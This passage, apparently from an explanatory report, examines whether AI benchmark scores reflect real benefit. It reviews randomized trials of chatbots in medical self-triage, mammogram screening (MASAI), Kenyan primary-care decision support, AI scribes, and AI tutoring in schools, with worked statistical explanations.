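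The 95% and the 49.1% come from different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the gap. Results under the stricter standard also seem to depend on the model's instructions. For its runs on version 1.1, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated clean-up, and to aim for code fit to merge. It scored 53.3% on the main set, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Without such instructions, users may get working code that a maintainer would send back. Even a change that a maintainer accepts may not have saved the programmer any time, which the trial of experienced programmers in the section on workplaces examines.

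### The Oxford experiment: adding the person

All the tests so far leave out the person who asks the question and uses the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford included that person in a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026). LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with symptoms at home and agreed on the right answers. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

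The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a comparison group that could use any other source, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
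| People without a chatbot | about 47% | about the same as with a chatbot |

The chatbots did not help people choose the right action, and people who used them were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who looked things up in their usual way.

Information was lost both when people described the symptoms to the chatbots and when they used the replies. Of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, 16 opened with a message that left out important details. The models also responded inconsistently. When two participants described similar signs of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more. Only about a third of users included one in their final answer, because they overlooked it or could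 not tell which of several suggestions was right.

Simpler tests would have missed the problem. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and results were better when another language model played the patient than with real people. Caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' trial had similar difficulty with the output, often rejecting good suggestions.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to people using chatbots today. The participants imagined someone else's symptoms, whereas a person who is really ill knows more and has more reason to be careful. The trials with real patients in the section on health care come closer to that situation. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may miss less information at the start if they ask better questions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking focused questions when the answer could change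 the outcome.

Somerstep and colleagues found that a newer model, Kimi K2.5, was still weak at asking for missing information. They removed key details from thousands of workplace requests, and most often the model asked for only some of them. Their test used a simulated user, which the Oxford results suggest is easier to help than a real one. A proper repeat of the Oxford study would again randomly assign members of the public to current chatbots or to their usual sources. Even if chatbots asked better questions, users would still overlook the right suggestion unless the reply made clear which one mattered most.

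### Three ways a good score can mislead

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* collects 28 cases in which a system scored well but then disappointed in use, and sorts most of them into three kinds of failure. The cases help explain what can go wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is because the researchers chose cases that show it.

Proxy displacement happens when people treat something easy to measure as if it were the thing they care about. For example, US health systems picked patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted each patient's future medical costs, although the aim was to find those with the greatest need. Cost and need differ, partly because health systems spend less on some patients than on others who are just as ill. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the bias would have raised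 the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Temporal collapse means mistaking a good short-term result for a lasting one. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression after two to three weeks, but systematic reviews of such chatbots found only weak and mixed evidence of benefit over longer periods. Judging what a student has learned by an essay written with a chatbot is the same mistake.

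Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides failure in particular groups or places. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained AI systems to recognise the disease in chest X-rays. Some systems instead learned to recognise the hospital, the scanner or the patient's position, which correlated with the diagnosis in the training images, and they failed on images from elsewhere.

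The hospital sepsis alarm is an older example of a system that did well in its developer's own tests but poorly in an outside one. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a specialised system that warned staff when a patient seemed at risk. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 2018 and 2019 records from a Michigan hospital system. The alarm missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert for 18% of all patients. About 7% of patients had sepsis, so among 1,000 patients it would have caught about 23 of 70 cases and gone off for roughly 157 people who did not have it.

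Those figures do not measure whether the alarm gave doctors new information. Wong and colleagues found that only 7% of the patients with sepsis both triggered the alarm and had not received timely antibiotics. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* does not classify the alarm under any of its three failures, but distributional concealment fits best because the good results did not carry over to a new hospital. The case is not direct evidence about today's general-purpose models, but it shows why hospitals should test a system on their own patients before relying on the seller's score.

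The paper's remedy is to measure the change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C lists results, such as decision quality, safety or how much the person remembers, for one kind of person with one goal in one setting. Comparing what people can do with the AI to what they could do unaided at the same moment shows how much it helps now, while comparing their ability after using it to their ability before they ever used it shows whether the gain lasts.

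### The case for tests as early indicators

The people who build these benchmarks never claimed to measure benefit. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that adoption rates and growth figures are slow to show the effects of a new technology, as they were with electricity. Testing models directly gives an earlier view of which kinds of work AI might affect. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but think that even a model with a perfect score would change jobs more than replace them, with workers spending less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

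*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, which criticises reliance on benchmarks, supports using them to track progress and for low-stakes purposes. It objects only to treating a high score as sufficient evidence where mistakes have serious consequences. It also accepts that harder, newer tests would help with memorised answers. Such tests would not have fixed the health-cost algorithm, because no test of how well it predicted costs could show who needed care. The paper defends the expense of long user studies by arguing that the harm they prevent can cost more, but it gives no figures comparing the two.

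Researchers have hardly tested whether these early indicators predict later outcomes. Wan and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their scores predict changes in employment, wages or productivity. Coding is the most encouraging case, because Brand and Burnham found that programmers sped up parts of their work as the tools improved. In the Oxford experiment, however, near-perfect answers from the models did not help the people using them.

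Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. The best agent failed 97.5% of freelance projects in 2025, so few clients could have replaced a freelancer with an agent working alone on such projects. A score of 74% on GDPval does not show whether the medical equipment company's customers get their quotes sooner or pay less.

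## Randomized trials in health care

In the Oxford experiment, members of the public asked chatbots about hypothetical symptoms. Researchers have also run randomized trials in working clinics, where health workers used AI with real patients. Two of these trials followed thousands of patients after their visit: a Swedish trial of a specialised system that reads mammograms, and a Kenyan trial of a general-purpose model that checks clinicians' decisions. The AI improved process measures in both trials, but its effect on patients' health is much less certain.

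### MASAI: sorting mammograms

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each scan, because the second catches some cancers the first misses. But most scans are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Software made the assignment after the scan, so neither the woman nor the person taking the images knew her group, but the radiologists did.

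Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. The AI system, Transpara, had learned from more than 200,000 examinations, including older scans on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. It gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which decided what happened next:

- With a score of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the scan.
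- With a score of 10, two radiologists read it.
- With a score of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw after a first look without the marks.
- If the scan was in the riskiest 1%, radiologists called the woman back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Radiologists could see the score throughout and always made the final decision. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

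The sorting worked well among the first 80,000 women. The 7% of scans in the AI group that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 scans.

Two papers reported results for the whole trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the reading workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added two years of follow-up.

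| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The clearest gain is the 44% cut in readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but at 50 scans an hour, the cut would save one radiologist about 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women. This is a process measure, and the time saved helps women only if clinics use it for something that matters to patients, such as faster follow-up of suspicious scans.

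Screening also found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with a 95% interval of 9% to 51%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was the same in both groups.

### Why "12% fewer" is not a proven reduction

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Some were visible on the earlier scan and others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so the researchers made them the trial's main measure.

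MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This design suits a method whose main attraction is something other than better results, in this case less work for radiologists. The margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers.

It passed, because the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper end of the 95% interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, including no difference. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

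Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11 among about 106,000 women. The 12% is the trial's best single estimate, but the trial did not establish a reduction. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel that strongly favours AI-supported reading also describes the reduction as non-significant.

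A standard formula shows how large a trial would have to be to settle the question:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the AI. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With rates of 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, n is about 590,000, so the trial would need nearly 1.2 million women.

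England has begun recruiting for a larger trial (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Assuming two equal groups and Sweden's rates, a trial of that size would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall in interval cancers, but only about a 60% chance of detecting a 12% fall.

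### Finding more cancers and preventing harm

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the comparison group. The improvement came almost entirely from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93).

The two groups were large and similar, so they should have developed about the same number of cancers. If most of the 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer one round earlier can mean milder treatment and a better chance of survival. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads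 to unnecessary treatment. Finding more harmless cancers would also raise a test's sensitivity.

The types of cancer suggest that overdiagnosis is not the whole explanation. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread, and these carry the greater risk of overdiagnosis. About half of them were high-grade, and so more likely to become dangerous, while the lowest grade did not increase. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

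MASAI does not show whether AI-supported reading prevents deaths, because it followed women for two years and many deaths from breast cancer happen much later. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, calls lower mortality a potential benefit if later studies confirm the results. Miranda Gómez adds that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness, and that it used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists.

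Many Swedish regions have begun using AI support anyway. This is reasonable on the present evidence, because the method saves a great deal of scarce staff time and the trial found no sign of harm. However, AI support has not been proven to improve survival.

A better version of the software may not reduce interval cancers much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared MASAI's version with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

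AI may do more to reduce interval cancers by choosing which women should have a different scan. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds cancers that mammograms miss, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which a specialised AI system scored mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. Researchers invited women in the top 6.9% of scores to take part, and randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not.

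*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the main results of ScreenTrustMRI for 1,315 women. Within 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women offered MRI had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 without MRI. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 3 women against 17. The AI had selected the women in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of MRI on women whom the AI considered high-risk and did not compare the AI with another way of choosing them. In an earlier trial, offering MRI to women with very dense breasts reduced interval cancers by 4.1 per 1,000, compared with 19.4 in ScreenTrustMRI. This suggests that the AI was better than breast density at selecting women for MRI, although the trials differed in other ways.

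### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see the patients and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reply appears as a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still reject the advice.

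*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. When staff later phoned the patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

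Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) used a patient outcome as the main measure of the trial they reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the records system with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Assigning officers instead of patients prevented officers from applying what they learned from the AI to patients in the comparison group. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

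The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. A failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged the reported events without knowing who had used the AI.

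Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers calculated an odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 means the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

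Process measures did improve. The panel read the records of 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes, and the odds of a better rating on each were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the study to the AI.

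### How raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions

The raw failure rates slightly favour ordinary care, while the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI. This can happen if one group has more patients from the clinics where treatment fails most often. An invented example shows how:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 failed (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 failed (4.0%) |
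| Clinic B, healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 failed (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 failed (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 failed (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 failed (2.1%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients went to clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic corrects for this by comparing patients at the same clinic and then combining the results.

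The Kenyan clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. The Pipeline clinic had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the comparison group, while Zimmerman had 1,088 and 401. Chance can easily produce such a split, since each clinic had only about six officers on average. These uneven numbers are the most likely reason for the change of direction.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise because it rests on 196 failures across 16 clinics, or about 12 per clinic. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of that agreement comes from the method, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

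### Why better process did not show as better health

One reason is that few treatments failed. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that had cut diagnostic errors by 16% in the earlier study. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients, four times the planned number, based on the formula above and the trial's own allowances for patients who share a clinician and for people lost to follow-up.

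Hospitalisation and death are more important but even rarer, with 14 cases among the analysed patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group. Researchers who advised on extending the trial calculated that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend it.

Co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change few outcomes. Follow-up of 14 days is also too short to show the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

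Clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the AI's messages to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. In the earlier study, the effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues offered no extra incentives because they wanted to study routine use.

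Better records may also exaggerate the improvement in care. The system let officers copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, and the expert panel judged diagnoses and treatment plans from those notes. A note could improve without any change in what the patient received. Prescribing changed little. Among the patients with fever whose records the researchers checked, officers gave antibiotics to 76% in the AI group and 79% in the comparison group. There was also no clear difference in the treatment of malaria, high blood pressure or malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

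Finally, Penda may have had less room to improve than most clinics. It already audits its clinicians, and an earlier reminder system, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The same tool might help more in a weaker clinic, but officers there might have less support in using it.

A newer model would not remove most of these limits. The panel judged only about 4% of the AI's red-alert messages unsafe or inappropriate, so bad advice was not the main problem in those cases. A stronger model might still catch problems that GPT-4o did not flag, but the panel's review of red alerts cannot show how many there were.

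Patients or their insurers may have saved a little money. Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient. But the researchers added this analysis after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and supporting the software.

The University of Birmingham describes the trial as one of the first to test generative AI on patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomized trials published in 2026. One tested a chatbot that helped patients move from primary care to a specialist, and the other tested a chatbot that supported primary care and was designed with the local community. For future trials, narrowing the question may be more practical than enlarging the sample. For example, a trial limited to people with high blood pressure could measure every patient's blood pressure after a year instead of waiting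 for rare failures.

### AI note-taking for doctors

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then corrects. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomized trial of 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), covering 72,000 patient visits. One group used Microsoft's DAX, another used a product called Nabla, and a third worked as usual. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than those who worked as usual. It describes the effects of both tools on burnout only as potential benefits.

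Doctors need to check the notes that AI scribes draft. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review of the scribe trials, reports that the UCLA scribes made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. Checking takes time, and any error a doctor misses stays in the patient's record.

Two smaller randomized trials focused on burnout. At UW Health in Wisconsin, 66 doctors and other practitioners started using a scribe in three waves of 22, in random order. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a clinically meaningful fall in burnout scores. Xi (2026), *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, adds that exhaustion fell but professional fulfilment did not clearly improve. At Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues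 (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, tested two scribes in a crossover trial, in which participants switch conditions partway through. The review reports that burnout and time spent on notes both fell.

Clinicians in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement in reported burnout may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. Users may also overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study without randomization, computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most users believed they had saved hours a week. The logs covered only the heaviest users, and burnout did not change.

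Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Coauthor Rebecca Mishuris considers the time savings too small to fully explain changes in burnout. Scribes may make work less tiring even if they save little time, because doctors no longer have to type while listening.

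The size of the time saving is still uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined the available studies and estimated a small reduction in documentation time, but the 95% interval ran from a large reduction to a moderate increase. It found only two randomized trials of scribes to include.

There is little evidence that patients get appointments sooner. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and reported better access to urgent care after 30 days and a fall in burnout from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during that month could explain part of both results.

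In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers at a hospital in Singapore timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. Documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. The 0.8 minutes saved on documentation was only about 6% of the 13.7 minutes that each patient took. To shorten waiting lists, a clinic would have to combine these small savings into extra appointments.

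Patients got more of the clinician's attention when the scribe was used. Clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation with it and 70% without it. Of the 39 patients surveyed after a visit with the scribe, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

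## Randomized trials in schools

In November 2026, researchers at Stanford University reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found that only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues explain the selection in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), where K-12 means kindergarten through high school. Of the 868 newest papers, 201 used a randomized trial or some other comparison group, and 32 of the 868 passed the review.

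Even the 52 studies are a weak basis for school policy. Most of the new ones tested university students, and only five tested students' use of AI in American schools. Some researchers have pooled many studies into averages that favor AI in education, but *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a new review found those averages deeply flawed.

### Learning from AI and handing work to it

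Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand something than when they had it do the work. In one trial, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or ordinary study resources. The ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the other group, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

In another trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked the AI for explanations than among those who mainly had it draft text. But the students chose how to use the AI, and the more diligent ones may have asked for more explanations, which could account for the difference.

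Studying with AI does not always help either. Among 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot, although students preferred the chatbot. American college students learned more when GPT-5 explained the right answer immediately than when it first gave encouragement and hints. Schwartz (2026) concludes in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, published in Education Week, that overall, some uses look more promising than others, but almost all come with caveats.

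### Mathematics practice in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial that tested nearly 1,000 high school students with and without AI. The trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

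The researchers randomly assigned three kinds of help for the practice problems. One group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Compared with students who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
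|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with AI available | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam afterwards, without AI | 17% lower | little or no difference |

These are relative changes. If students without AI averaged 30 marks out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, GPT Base users would have averaged about 44 on the practice and 25 on the exam, and GPT Tutor users about 68 on the practice. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch, getting through the practice without doing the thinking it was meant to encourage. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students without AI.

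Only the score without AI shows what a student has learned, because a score with AI, like an essay written with a chatbot, partly reflects the AI's work. These students will probably have AI for the rest of their lives, which is a good reason to measure performance with AI on some office tasks. It is a weaker reason in school mathematics, because later topics build on earlier ones and a person who cannot solve a problem has trouble noticing when the AI gets it wrong.

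The exam should also come some time after the lesson, because students forget, but few trials have waited long. Walker and colleagues found American studies in which gains lasted three days to a week, but no evidence on whether they last much longer. Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a 2026 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, once students lose access to the AI.

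### An after-school program in Nigeria

The World Bank's trial in Benin City had better results. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, opened an after-school English program to first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, at nine public schools. About half of those eligible applied, and the researchers chose participants by lottery.

The program followed the national curriculum and ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, with two 90-minute sessions a week. Students worked in pairs at a shared computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied an opening prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers, then walked around keeping students on task. Students attended 72% of the sessions on average.

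Students who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of d standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to:

new percentile = 100 × Φ(d)

Φ(d) is the share of a bell curve that lies below d. When d is 0.23, Φ(d) is 0.59, so a student in the middle of a group of 100 would overtake about nine others. On a test with an average of 50 marks and a standard deviation of 15, the gain would be about 3.5 marks.

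The paper's headline effect is larger, at 0.31, but it comes from a test that also included questions about AI and digital skills, which the program taught directly. The more convincing result is an effect of 0.21 on the schools' regular third-term English exam, which covered the whole year's work. That is enough to move a median student to the 58th percentile. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which confirms the calculations but not their interpretation.

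The trial measures the effect of the whole program, including up to 18 hours of extra supervised English, so the chatbot may account for only part of the gain. De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to between 1.5 and 2 years of ordinary schooling. The estimate is this high because students in these schools usually progress slowly, and the same gain would equal far less time in a school where students learn more each year. They also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions. The upper figure would move an average student past 98% of the others, but it assumes that every extra session adds as much as the first few, which a six-week trial cannot test.

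### Helping the tutor instead of the student

Tutor CoPilot uses a language model to suggest what a human tutor should say next during an online mathematics session. It avoids the crutch problem because students never use it. Walker and colleagues include a two-month trial of the tool with 900 tutors and 1,800 students from American schools that serve many low-income families.

Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic, and those with less experienced or lower-rated tutors gained most. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) link the gain to tutors with the tool asking more guiding questions and giving away fewer answers.

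A broader tool for teachers did less well. In another Turkish trial in Walker and colleagues' review, 193 teachers of 2,816 students either had a GPT-4o chatbot for a semester or worked as usual. Average exam scores did not change, students' motivation and confidence fell, and scores dropped among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to write materials, which they changed little before using. Such a tool may still save teachers time, as the section on government offices discusses. Tutor CoPilot may have worked better because it gave short suggestions that a tutor had to use immediately with a particular student, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

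### The largest trials of 2026

The largest recent trial in Walker and colleagues' review tested GPT-4o messages with 28,833 undergraduates in an online economics course. Midterm scores rose modestly, but final exam scores did not. Two of the largest trials in schools took place in the Hamilton County district in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested more than 6,000 students, but in a single lesson. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed fewer students for two school years, in what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutoring program in public schools.

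Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that provides online lessons and exercises. Khanmigo uses OpenAI's technology and, like GPT Tutor, asks guiding questions and withholds answers. In each of 18 middle schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools already included some mathematics software.

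Being assigned to the program raised scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.4. Over a school year the gain was about 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. In the second year, students who stayed in the remedial sessions throughout gained an estimated 0.14 standard deviations, enough to reach the 56th. Intensive human tutoring typically adds 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year, but it costs several thousand dollars per student, while this program cost about $15. Khan Academy also uses the test behind these scores to choose each student's exercises, so the program may have suited that test better than it would others. Results from Tennessee's state exam, which would help show whether this is the case, are not yet available.

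The AI probably contributed little to even this small gain. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gain was about what they would expect, based on other research, from the same hours on Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk".

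Students also made little use of another AI tutoring program. They were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions, but LA School Report describes them using it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that most students do not use it that way. Making a tutor easier to reach may not increase use. After Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by default in January 2026, students messaged it no more often than before.

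To isolate the effect of the AI, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave all students the same practice platform, NUMI, and randomly assigned some of them an AI tutor as well. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. A test a week later showed no clear improvement overall. The most hopeful result came from students who had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Among them, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on one kind of question they had practised, though chance could explain the difference.

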